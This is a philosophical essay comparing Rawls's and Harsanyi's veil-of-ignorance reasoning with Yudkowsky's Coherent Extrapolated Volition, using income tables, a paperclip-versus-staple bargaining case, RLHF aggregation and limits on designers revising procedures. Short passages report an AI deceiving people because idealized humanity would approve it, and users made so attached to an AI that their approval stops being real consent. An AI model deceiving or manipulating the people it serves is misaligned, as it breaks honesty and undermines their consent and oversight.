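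Rawls lists the elements of the choice with alternatives for each, and marks the ones he has adopted with asterisks. The parties, for example, could be continuing persons such as heads of families, single individuals, or associations such as churches and states. The first five elements, which don't include what the parties know or how they treat risk, allow 108 combinations. According to Dworkin, Rawls accepts that one interpretation of the contract leads to average utility.

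Chung lists five further assumptions that affect the outcome: whether the choosers may use probabilities, their attitude to risk, their rule of choice, the shape of people's utility functions, and what the principles distribute (income, welfare or something else). He adds that these assumptions tend to go together; for instance, maximin looks more sensible if the probabilities are hidden from the choosers.

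The table collects the results for A, B and C. The classes are of equal size except in the second row.

| Chances | How the choosers decide | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Highest average income | Always | Never | Never |
| Equal for each person, with 60, 30 and 10 percent of C's people in its lowest, middle and highest class | Highest average income | Never | Always | Never |
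| Equal | Expected utility, with a fixed coefficient of risk aversion | Below 0.63 | 0.63 to 6.9 | Above 6.9 |
| Equal | Buchak's rule, with each probability raised to a power | Below 1.65 | 1.65 to 4.1 | Above 4.1 |
| Equal | Highest average above a guaranteed minimum | Minimum of 4 or less | Above 4, up to 10 | Above 10, up to 12 |
| Equal as a best guess | Mixture of lowest and average income, by weight on the lowest | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
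| Unknown | Hurwicz's rule, by weight on the worst outcome | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| Unknown | Minimax regret | Always | Never | Never |
| Unknown | Maximin | Never | Never | Always |

A wins only if the choosers are extremely cautious or insist on a minimum that B just misses. B wins over a wide middle range, but this depends on the incomes in the example as well as on the choosers. If the lowest class in B had 6 instead of 10, B would not win at any weight under Hurwicz's rule or under the mixture of lowest and average income. The choosers would switch straight from C to A as the weight on the worst outcome rose. Anyone who wants a particular verdict can therefore get it by adjusting the options, without changing the veil of ignorance.

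The table supports Stefánsson's skeptical suggestion that the veil of ignorance can't settle the debate. Some of the important assumptions are also hard to notice. Daskal argues that a fundamental disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi comes from the continuity axiom, which looks harmless. If you prefer an income of 48 to 10 and 10 to 4, the axiom requires that you find some gamble between 48 and 4 exactly as good as 10 for certain. A chooser who won't accept any risk of having only 4, however small, violates the axiom. So does Harsanyi's traveler if she refuses the flight to Chicago however unlikely a crash is.

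But the description matters less if Rawls and Harsanyi usually recommend the same policies. Harsanyi thinks they do in most situations. The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed, and added that maximin would have unacceptable consequences in a world where the two theories really differed. Harsanyi replies that they do differ in some important cases. Still, he is willing to use maximin as an approximation when working out tax rates, because it needs less information about how people's utilities compare.

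One of Harsanyi's cases is a poor country that can't start its economy growing without some limits on civil liberties. He objects that Rawls would forbid even a small restriction, however much growth it produced. But Rawls gives liberty priority only once conditions allow people to exercise it effectively, which weakens the example. Both might permit the restriction at first and disagree later, when the country is richer.

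When one society is better than another for every class, all the choosers in the table prefer it. A society with incomes of 13, 25 and 50 would beat A, B and C under every rule, because each class would have more than in any of them. Chung argues from an economic model that real choices may sometimes be like this, because utilitarian policies could leave everybody better off than Rawls's principles would if people differ enough in how productive they are. If he is right, there is no dispute to settle in those cases. The original position was meant for cases where somebody has to lose, and in those the choosers in the table do not all agree.

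Harsanyi has one more defense against the charge that he chose his description for its result. His aggregation theorem reaches a weighted sum of utilities without a veil or equal chances, so the sum doesn't depend on how he describes a veiled chooser. Two arguments for the same formula are harder to dismiss than one, but each assumes that rational preferences between gambles follow expected utility, so anyone who shares Buchak's view of risk will reject both.

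## Which of these choices return when an AI extrapolates human volition?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces the idea behind CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him, since he asked for it only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B.

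Nobody can observe a volition directly, so the AI needs a procedure to work out what Fred would want from what it knows about his mind and the world. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a dynamic, and he calls the one the programmers write the initial dynamic because it may later replace itself. In the box example, the dynamic only has to correct one false belief. But Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how this Fred would want someone to program a very powerful one. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Some of his wishes already apply, though. He wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

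### From Fred to humanity

CEV extends this from Fred to everybody. Yudkowsky defines it as what we would wish if we were better placed to wish well. Each clause of the definition either describes an improvement or specifies how to use the results.

If we "knew more", we would ask for the box with the diamond. If we "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky also includes thinking better, we would find easier ways to get what we want. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.

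The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" deals with wishes we would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but gives the excuse that Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If it faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

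Yudkowsky also wants the AI to work out what we would want if we had "grown up farther together". He doesn't want it to extrapolate what each of us would become "alone in a padded cell", because people develop in each other's company, and he thinks some of what makes them kind comes from that.

The AI then looks for wishes that converge and support each other. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. The last two clauses apply our wishes to the procedure itself. A person's volition should include only the desires and traits that the person would want included, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

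Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when you would refuse the banana if you got it but complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. It is short if you would readily agree, medium if you would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and long if you could make no sense of it. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B and medium for his rejection of the murder.

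Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should extrapolate his wishes only a short distance, because we are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering. If their friend Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't put the same limit on a very powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between such an AI shooting Fred and warning him that his wish would kill him, then granting it anyway.

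### Knowing more and still knowing who you are

The table sets these choices beside those of Rawls and Harsanyi.

| Choice | Rawls | Harsanyi | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People alive at the same time | Every member of the society | Everyone alive when the AI starts |
| What they know | General facts, but not their own place or aims | Everything except which person they will be | More than they know now, including who they are |
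| How they reason | All alike, so one can stand for the rest | One chooser on his own | As people who have grown up together |
| How they reach a verdict | Unanimous agreement | Highest average utility | Agreement, weighted by how strong and clear the wishes are |
| How they treat risk | Great caution about the worst place | Expected utility | More agreement needed to make something happen than to prevent it |

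The most important difference is that Rawls and Harsanyi make their choosers impartial by taking knowledge away, while CEV gives people more of it. Someone in the highest class of C, with an income of 48, would still know his class and exactly what he would lose in a move to A. Better information and faster thought give him no reason to count a poor person's losses equally with his own. If he does so, it is because he wishes to be a better person, or because growing up with the others has made him care about them.

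Yudkowsky has some hope of this, because hatreds tend to cancel out when each side of a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he also considers a world where only 20 percent of people care about being good. The other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80 percent would lose nothing by it. They might even vote to stop counting the wishes of the 20 percent.

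Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to write a list of rights into the initial dynamic because he thinks he would get several of them wrong and that choosing them for humanity would amount to taking over the world. Rawls's parties secure equal liberties first because any of them might turn out to belong to a persecuted minority, whereas the 80 percent in Yudkowsky's example already know that they don't.

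Adding knowledge can also change what people want in ways they might not welcome. For example, if you already knew a film, you wouldn't watch it. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to prove theorems about abstract patterns. It argues that either could have been the other in different circumstances, so there is no set of values that a person "really" wants.

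A commenter replies that your better-informed self would be asked what you, as you are, should want, not what it wants now. A person can recommend a film that he has no wish to see again. This answers the film example, but it makes the improved Fred an adviser to the present Fred. The improved Fred then has to judge the present Fred's life either by his own new aims or by the present Fred's aims. Rawls raised the same difficulty about Harsanyi's chooser, who has to evaluate both a monk's life and a racing driver's.

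### Infants, and people with a reason to be counted

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive, about six billion people when he wrote. They could decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. People not yet born would count only as far as the living want them to, much as future generations in Rawls's theory depend on what the present generation cares about.

Infants' volition is hard to extrapolate even though they are alive. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. The idea that it should comes from its genes and its parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into an enormously capable infant that never grew up. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise the same problem, because they may no longer be able to want the rescue that others would want for them.

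Yudkowsky uses the example to argue against an AI that simply grants each individual's own wish. Under CEV, everyone else's wishes about infants count too, and he expects most people to want babies to grow up. But he leaves the final answer to the extrapolated majority, and allows that a later civilization might side with the super-infants. So counting an infant as one person is not enough, because somebody still has to say what the infant wishes. Rawls has less trouble here, because a party can protect the infant's share of primary goods, which will be useful whatever the adult turns out to want.

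If the AI counts only the people alive when it starts, people also have a reason to change who is alive by then. Commenters on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* point out that people could gain influence by having children who share their values, or by killing those who don't. One commenter imagines the United States attacking Russia with nuclear weapons right before the AI starts. An earlier cut-off date would remove this motive but leave out everyone born after that date. Another suggestion is to count everyone who has ever lived, on the assumption that the slaveholders among them would reject slavery once the AI had extrapolated their values.

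### Weak majorities and strong objections

CEV depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Suppose that 60 people in 100 want something with a strength of 1 each, 10 oppose it with a strength of 8 each, and the other 30 don't care. If we add up the strengths, the supporters have 60 and the opponents 80, so the opponents win.

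Weighting wishes by their strength resembles Harsanyi's sum of utilities, and it needs a common unit in the same way. Yudkowsky doesn't supply one. He says a wish counts for more if the person feels more strongly about it or has a more settled philosophy behind it, but Harsanyi would have looked at what risks the person would take to get it. These measures can give the same wish different weights, since a fanatic may have a far more settled philosophy than a thoughtful person who has doubts but as much to lose.

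The AI should also be more willing to prevent things than to cause them. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

This sort of caution differs from that of Rawls's choosers. Suppose everyone in our three societies wants a higher income for themselves, and the AI multiplies every objection to a change by 4 before weighing it against the support. If society is in A and someone proposes B, the AI moves it to B, because the gains of 8 and 18 outweigh the objection of 4 × 2. Society then stays in B, because a move to C would bring a gain of 18 against an objection of 4 × 6. But if someone proposes C first, the AI moves society directly from A to C, because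 the gains of 8 and 36 outweigh the objection of 4 × 8. Society then stays in C, because the highest class would object strongly to either alternative.

So the verdict depends on where the society starts and what someone proposes first. If the AI multiplied objections by more than 13, it would leave every society unchanged, even C, whose lowest class is at 4. Such a rule against hasty action preserves the status quo, even when maximin would change it to help the people at the bottom.

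Yudkowsky noticed a related problem within two days of writing. If changes need a lot of agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' rules with better ones. He therefore demoted his rules about strength and caution, saying they might suit a world that CEV had created but belonged in the initial dynamic only if they didn't hinder it.

Yudkowsky's paper leaves open how far to extrapolate people's wishes, how to combine them, and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. He is firmer that the AI should include everyone alive, and that it should stop rather than guess if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. CEV may therefore produce no verdict if humanity turns out not to want anything coherent.

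### Deleting names but not creeds

Although the people in CEV have no veil, Yudkowsky uses something like one to defend the proposal. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world and that any other arrangement is unfair. Yudkowsky asks what the rest of us would want an AI programmer to do about Dennis. The programmer will delete our names from our advice before reading it, so we can't tell him to give the world to us instead. The best general policy we can then recommend is to ignore people like Dennis.

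This rule is weaker than either Rawls's veil or Harsanyi's, because Yudkowsky's adviser knows who she is and what she believes. She may use all of that in working out her advice, but can't name herself in the advice. The rule is closer to Rawls's ban on proper names in principles, which he adds to the veil.

A creed can easily satisfy the rule. "Study the Qur'an and carry out what it says" names no adviser, and a believer can sincerely recommend it as a policy for everyone. But behind either veil she would have to consider that she might be an atheist, because Rawls's choosers don't know their religion and Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, believer or unbeliever.

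Yudkowsky has a further test that deals more fully with creeds. People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmed the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who keep all their moral views but are brilliant, careful and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing such an AI, and decide to follow the same advice themselves. One of them suggests telling him to obey the Qur'an. Another objects that the American would never take that advice, so they have to find advice that he might accept and that would correct even his errors.

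Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and to extrapolate what he would think if he knew more and had grown up farther together with humanity. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would ask him to include the whole world. He concludes that he would give them the same advice.

The programmers can agree without a veil of ignorance because each side knows its own creed and expects the procedure to prove it right. Suppose the al-Qaeda programmers are 90 percent sure that people who knew more would accept Islam, and Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure that they would not. Both can happily accept the procedure, but at least one side will be badly disappointed. Rawls's choosers can't have this reason to agree, because they don't know their own creeds.

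The creed also affects how far believers would want the AI to extrapolate. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so Yudkowsky supposes that the programmers would want a medium distance, far enough to overcome today's muddled opposition. A believer who feared that more education would weaken people's faith would ask for a short distance instead. The paper doesn't settle the distance, so people with different creeds could still fight over it.

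Yudkowsky applies the test only to people who fear they may be wrong, which leaves out Dennis. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

### Adding up the extrapolated wishes

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem seems to offer a way to combine people's wishes once the AI has extrapolated them. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* puts the AI in the place of society. It keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but instead of shared indifference it assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that everybody has the same preference between at least one pair of options. The AI must then maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The post argues that people value equality because they are averse to risk, and that their utilities already allow for this. If designers added a further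 term for equality, the AI might choose an option that everyone thought worse than another.

One of the examples in the discussion shows how. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Antoinette's utility | Bernard's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her favorite | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1 | 1 |
| His favorite | 0 | 4 |

The AI will have to choose between the compromise and either her favorite or his, with equal chances. An AI that follows maximin picks the compromise either way, so they both get 1. An AI that adds up utilities picks the favorite either way, so each of them has an equal chance of getting 4 or 0 and can expect 2. Before they know which choice will come up, they both prefer the AI that adds up utilities. Gustafsson makes the same point against the difference principle with his coin toss.

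Several commenters noted that the conclusion is only as good as its assumptions. One observed that real people do not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and another presumed that extrapolation would first make their preferences rational. Yudkowsky's clauses don't guarantee this. Buchak thinks that reasonable people may care about the overall pattern of a gamble, and if so, they might still care about it no matter how much they knew or how long they thought. Designers who wanted to use the theorem would then have to impose the missing condition themselves.

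The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Many people reject adding up utilities because of the "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that the AI would give it everything. The post's solution is that the AI can multiply the monster's utility by a small number. That works, but somebody has to choose the number, and that choice also determines how many mild wishes it takes to outweigh a strong one. The same question arises with Yudkowsky's 60 percent and 10 percent.

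### Paperclips and staples

A commenter on the post asks what happens if the AI must also leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. In one example, two agents want to use up the universe. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. Without the AI, they would probably fight, and each would have a 0.3 chance of winning.

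| Outcome | Paperclip side | Staple side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Paperclips for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staples for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the AI makes paperclips for certain, the staple side gets nothing and would have done better to fight. The same is true of the paperclip side if the AI makes staples for certain. A coin toss leaves both sides better off than fighting, so an AI that must not make either side worse off has to prefer the toss to either certain outcome.

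No agent that maximizes expected utility can do this. If the AI gives paperclips a value of p and staples a value of s, the toss is worth

½p + ½s

which can't be greater than both p and s, because it lies halfway between them. With equal weights the AI is indifferent between all three options. If it counts the paperclip side's utility even slightly more, it makes paperclips and the staple side gets nothing. Diamond objected to Harsanyi with a similar case, in which a coin toss seemed the fairest way to allocate a single dose of a drug.

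One proposed solution is to toss the coin before building the AI. The two sides build an AI to make paperclips if it lands heads, or staples if it lands tails. Either AI maximizes expected utility, and each side has an even chance of getting its way. The commenter who raised the problem found this unsatisfying, because the two agents have to choose the odds themselves and the finished AI doesn't represent their shared preference.

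The arrangement also needs enforcement, because after the toss the loser would rather fight for a 0.3 chance than accept nothing, just as the loser in Binmore's coin toss demands another throw. It holds only if the AI is already strong enough to prevent a fight. Binmore complained that Harsanyi and Rawls had no right to invent an outside power that enforces their agreements, but a powerful enough AI would be such a power.

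### Concern or bargaining

Other commenters rejected the requirement that nobody end up worse off. They argued that if a man gets most of his happiness from keeping somebody enslaved, the AI should free the victim even though the man will be worse off. The person who proposed the requirement replied by asking whether CEV is about altruism or bargaining.

If coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is about altruism, the slaveholder's loss is no objection to it. But then it is less clear why a kind programmer should extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than only her own, which would already include the good of others. If CEV is a bargain, she includes other people so that they have no reason to stop her. Anyone who would lose from the project must then get at least what they could get by fighting it, and that may include the slaveholder.

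Yudkowsky gives reasons of both kinds. He wants to help people and protect everyone now alive. He also wants nobody to have a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, and he thinks the programmers have no right to a bigger say than anyone else.

The two aims lead to different results when power is unequal. Suppose the paperclip side would win a fight with a chance of 0.6 and the staple side with a chance of 0.2. A coin toss is no longer enough for the paperclip side, which needs a lottery that gives it at least a 0.6 chance of winning. The new odds make no difference to someone who cares equally about both sides. Rawls objected to Braithwaite's solution for the trumpeter and the pianist because it rewarded the one who could make the better threat, and a bargain over AI would do the same. It would also give nothing to infants or people not yet born on their own account, since they can't threaten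 anyone.

One commenter tried to combine the two ideas by suggesting that a bargain can leave some people worse off as long as nobody can tell beforehand who they will be. This is in effect a real veil of ignorance, since people must actually not know their place. The reply was that they must be unable to find out even by studying the AI's full design. Otherwise they would study it, and anyone who found he would lose would try to shut the project down.

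That condition is hard to meet for societies A, B and C, because most people know roughly which class they belong to. A rich person can still use an imaginary veil to see what would be fair, but it gives him no new self-interested reason to accept it.

### Disagreement in the training of language models

AI developers already have to combine conflicting wishes, though they extrapolate very little. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this method works when people disagree. Under idealized conditions, the scoring model ranks answers the way the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule,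 would. An answer ranks high if people would often prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Such comparisons provide little information about how much people care. In the example with 60 mild supporters and 10 strong opponents, about 86 percent of those with a preference would pick the supporters' side, although the opponents' wishes add up to more. Halpern and colleagues give a related example in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities scores the first answer higher. They report that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which answer such a rule should favor, but two per person can be enough under some mild assumptions. So developers who ask each person for only one comparison have ruled out some of the options between Rawls and Harsanyi before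 they choose a principle.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a trained scoring model may rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the lower-ranked answer. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one limited set of parameters, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. This would violate the condition that *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* treats as beyond dispute. Halpern and colleagues don't think perfect unanimity is common in practice, but every standard voting rule satisfies the condition.

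Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify having the AI maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. They also describe several ways to limit how much this can harm individuals. Developers can maximize the sum while capping the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case of this approach. Another option is random dictatorship, in which the AI picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, and if everyone wants the same thing, they get it.

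These rules give very different answers to the paperclips case. Suppose 51 people in 100 want paperclips and 49 want staples, all equally strongly, and each side would still have a 0.3 chance of winning a fight. The table includes the maximal lottery, a rule from Halpern and colleagues' survey that chooses among options at random when no option beats all the others by majority vote.

| Rule | Chance of paperclips | Chance of staples |
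|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% |
| Highest total, with nobody worse off than in a fight | 70% | 30% |
| Random dictatorship | 51% | 49% |
| Highest total, with nobody worse off than if the AI chose at random | 50% | 50% |

The maximal lottery gives the staple side nothing, because paperclips win a direct vote. The two rules with a guarantee differ only in the baseline they compare the result with. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare each person's welfare with what that person would get if the system chose between the options at random. This baseline doesn't depend on who would win a fight, so it is better suited to impartial concern than to bargaining. But a rule with either guarantee ranks a lottery above both certain outcomes, so it violates the expected-utility conditions that justified the weighted sum.

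Some recent proposals avoid extrapolating humanity's wishes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what is right still depends on what humanity would want, and nobody can check what humanity would want without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If idealized humanity approved of a well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but theirs would not. They don't trust actual majorities either. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable.

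Kazeev and Phan compare their limits to Rawls's primary goods, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with accurate information and predictable rules. But the limits are more like his equal liberties, because the AI may not trade them away for other benefits. Neither the limits nor the liberties determine which of A, B and C to choose. An honest, accurate and lawful AI could help run any of the three, and Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the people concerned.

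*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also argues that users and communities should decide what an AI aims for. It distinguishes a system that people have authorized to hold them to their own higher goals from one that sets those goals for them. Fred could ask the first kind of system to help him overcome his hatred of Steve. The system would then have his actual consent, whereas CEV relies on what he would wish. This works well for goals that people can pursue separately. But the three classes in our example have to live in one society, so if the lowest class asks for A and the highest asks for C, somebody still has to decide how to weigh their requests.

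## May the designers change the procedure after seeing its result?

Suppose some designers write a procedure for extrapolating and combining people's wishes, try it on our three societies, and find that it picks C. They are sure that nobody should have to live on 4 so that others can have 48. If they follow Rawls's method, they can change the procedure, perhaps by making the extrapolated people more cautious, until it picks a society they can accept.

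Yudkowsky allows much less of this. He calls it gerrymandering when designers try one workable procedure after another to find one that suits them especially well. He would let them abandon a procedure that had clearly failed, though. If most of humanity turned out to be selfish and voted to stop counting everybody else, the designers could extrapolate something different, such as an idealized generic human or an imaginary civilization of unusually kind people. But he would give them only about three tries, and he regards anyone who needs more as incompetent.

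### How much influence is three tries?

Yudkowsky measures the designers' influence in bits. Choosing among n alternatives takes log₂ n bits, so three tries give the designers about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries, which he would be extremely reluctant to allow, would give them 4.

Suppose the designers privately want A, and each new procedure has an independent 10 percent chance of picking it. Their chance of getting A rises to 27 percent with three tries, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and to 81 percent with sixteen.

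A limit of 1.6 bits is tiny compared with everything that could happen in the future, but it is just enough to choose among three societies. If the designers know of one procedure that leads to A, another that leads to B and a third that leads to C, three tries let them have whichever they like. The limit would stop them from arranging the fine details of the future, but they could still settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi.

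The limit also counts only the procedures that the designers have run, so someone who already knows that maximin picks A can write maximin into the first draft and never need a second. Yudkowsky writes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he accepts that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference whether they like it or not.

Refusing to revise the procedure stops the designers from adding more of their own opinions, but the first draft already contains some, and its mistakes may remain. Rawls changed his parties' motives because he disliked the result that they would save nothing, and this improved his theory. But he had to decide that the result was wrong, and designers who do the same will bring in their own moral views each time.

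Designers can spot some errors in a procedure before they see its result. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads Fred's wishes from the waving leaves. We can reject this procedure without knowing its result. Designers notice other errors only because the result looks odd, and how they respond then matters.

Suppose that 60 percent of C's people are in its lowest class and 10 percent in its highest, as in an earlier example. The designers look into why their procedure picked C and find that it weights each class equally, when they had meant to weight each person equally. Correcting this lowers C's average from 24 to 13.2, so the procedure picks B. They could defend this correction even if it had changed the result from B to C, but they could not defend raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 0.5 to 2 in the same way if their only reason was that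 they disliked C.

A reasonable rule is that the designers may look for a mistake because a verdict surprised them, but must justify any correction without appealing to the verdict. This rule is hard to follow honestly because people search harder for mistakes when they dislike the result. If the designers check their procedure only when it picks C, they will miss any mistake that leads it to pick B.

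### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky writes that programmers must not adjust a CEV that is already running, but may refuse to go on at any point before they set it irrevocably in motion. They might also appoint what he calls a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the extrapolated outcome and decides only whether to proceed or stop.

The argument for having a judge is that nobody should trust a procedure with the future before seeing that it works better than they do. The argument against is that a judge could reject a good future because it offends the values of an earlier time. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if it led there. He thinks something in a good future is certain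 to horrify us too, so a judge's horror is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

The judge may also face questions that a broad mind doesn't help answer. In the case of the infants who never grow up, the judge would see weeping parents and read sophisticated moral arguments for letting the infants go their own way. Yudkowsky strongly expects people not to want this, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

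He would rather some judges didn't look at the result. If his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers saw that everyone ends up an atheist, they would be tempted to change the procedure, so he wants them to go on believing that Islam will triumph. But the same reasoning applies to a tolerant American judge who expects tolerance to triumph.

A yes-or-no verdict limits the Last Judge to one bit of influence only if a refusal ends the project. If the designers write a new procedure after each refusal, a judge who wants A can reject C, then B, and then accept A, so the Last Judge also needs the limit on tries. Even with both limits, a judge is much better at stopping an AI that would turn everyone into paperclips than at deciding between B and C, since a careful person might accept either.

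### Letting the procedure correct itself

Under CEV's definition, the AI makes some corrections instead of the designers, because it is to extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". If people would predictably object to a rule later, the AI changes it now. The designers' first draft would then be only a starting point.

Yudkowsky sees that you can't find out what wisdom is by asking what you would call wisdom if you were wiser, because you would already need to know what "wiser" means. You can instead start from your present idea of wisdom, ask what a person who was wise in that sense would mean by the word, and repeat the question with each new answer until the answer stops changing.

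We can test this on groups of choosers behind a veil. Each group has an equal chance of being in each class and uses its present rule to compare three rules it might adopt. We then see whether it wants to change. The figures are what each rule is worth to each group.

| Choosers | A rule that picks A | A rule that picks B | A rule that picks C | Rule they adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected income | 12 | 20 | 24 | The one that picks C |
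| Risk-aversion coefficient of 2 | 12 | 16.36 | 9.35 | The one that picks B |
| Maximin | 12 | 10 | 4 | The one that picks A |

Each group endorses the rule it already has, so asking again will not change anything. All three procedures are stable, but they still give different results. "Do whatever Dennis wants" is also stable, because Dennis wants to own the world and would endorse a rule that lets him.

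Self-endorsement eliminates some rules. In Gustafsson's coin toss, people who keep to the difference principle can expect less than people who commit beforehand to letting the result stand. By the principle's own standard, the lowest expectation, they should replace it. Random dictatorship also fails if the person drawn may choose the AI's future rule. If she wants paperclips, she will abolish the draw and order paperclips permanently. So a fairly even-handed rule can fail the test while Dennis's rule passes it.

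Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions may settle at different endpoints, each best by its own standard, though they may also all reach the same one. The AI could survey the endpoints to see whether one obviously stands out. If several remain, he doesn't mind which we get, as long as it is a nice place to live. This is sensible if A, B and C are all nice places to live, but someone with an income of 4 in C may not think that C is.

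He does have a good reason to prefer some starting points. An AI that begins by acting on humanity's collective volition could later decide to grant each individual's wish, but if it begins with individual wishes, nobody can change the rules for how people affect each other. He therefore starts with the version that people can leave. The choosers in the table could also leave their rules, but they stay because they see no reason to go.

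### Is there an ideal procedure to find?

The same difficulty arises for a single person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that the novel would do this to you, you might call it brainwashing. But if your idealized self has read it, he will say that it showed him something true.

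Letting the idealized self choose the procedure is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Many processes, including brainwashing, also produce people who are glad to have gone through them. Relying on the procedure you prefer today would exempt your present opinions about procedures from the scrutiny that all your other opinions get. Adding more checks doesn't help much either, because if ten copies of you think for a thousand years, we can still ask why the procedure doesn't use a hundred.

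Carlsmith concludes that you can't forever try to approximate the person you would become in ideal conditions. You can treat possible future selves as advisers, but you have to decide which of them to trust, and that choice partly makes you who you are. This may be a good answer for one person, but when an AI acts for everyone, whoever decides which extrapolated people to trust is deciding for others too.

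Some philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that we construct moral truths through a rational procedure instead of discovering them. This suggests that designers could give an AI the procedure and let it work out the values. Spizzirri replies in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that somebody still has to specify the procedure. Korsgaard, Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas each propose one, and they disagree radically about what results it gives. We can't determine which is right from records of how people behave. For instance, most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a guaranteed minimum, but a follower of Rawls can reply that the students knew too much about themselves.

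Spizzirri also rejects asking people how they would like their conflicting values reconciled. People disagree about that too, so the designers would either have to ask how to reconcile those disagreements, and so on, or make an arbitrary choice.

According to Spizzirri, specifications become a trap when they stop changing in response to what they govern. Suppose developers train an AI to get users' explicit approval before it acts. Later, users become so attached to the AI that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval still meets the developers' definition of consent, but the AI's success has made that definition inadequate. Retraining the AI now and then only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. Spizzirri wants AI systems whose values and even concepts keep developing through interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

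This is a strong reason not to freeze the first draft, and it counts against a strict limit of three tries. But a system that stays open has to treat some influences as reasons and others as manipulation, or its values will come from whoever talks to it most. Somebody has to specify which influences are which, too. Keeping the question open also doesn't settle whether the AI should help run A, B or C in the meantime.

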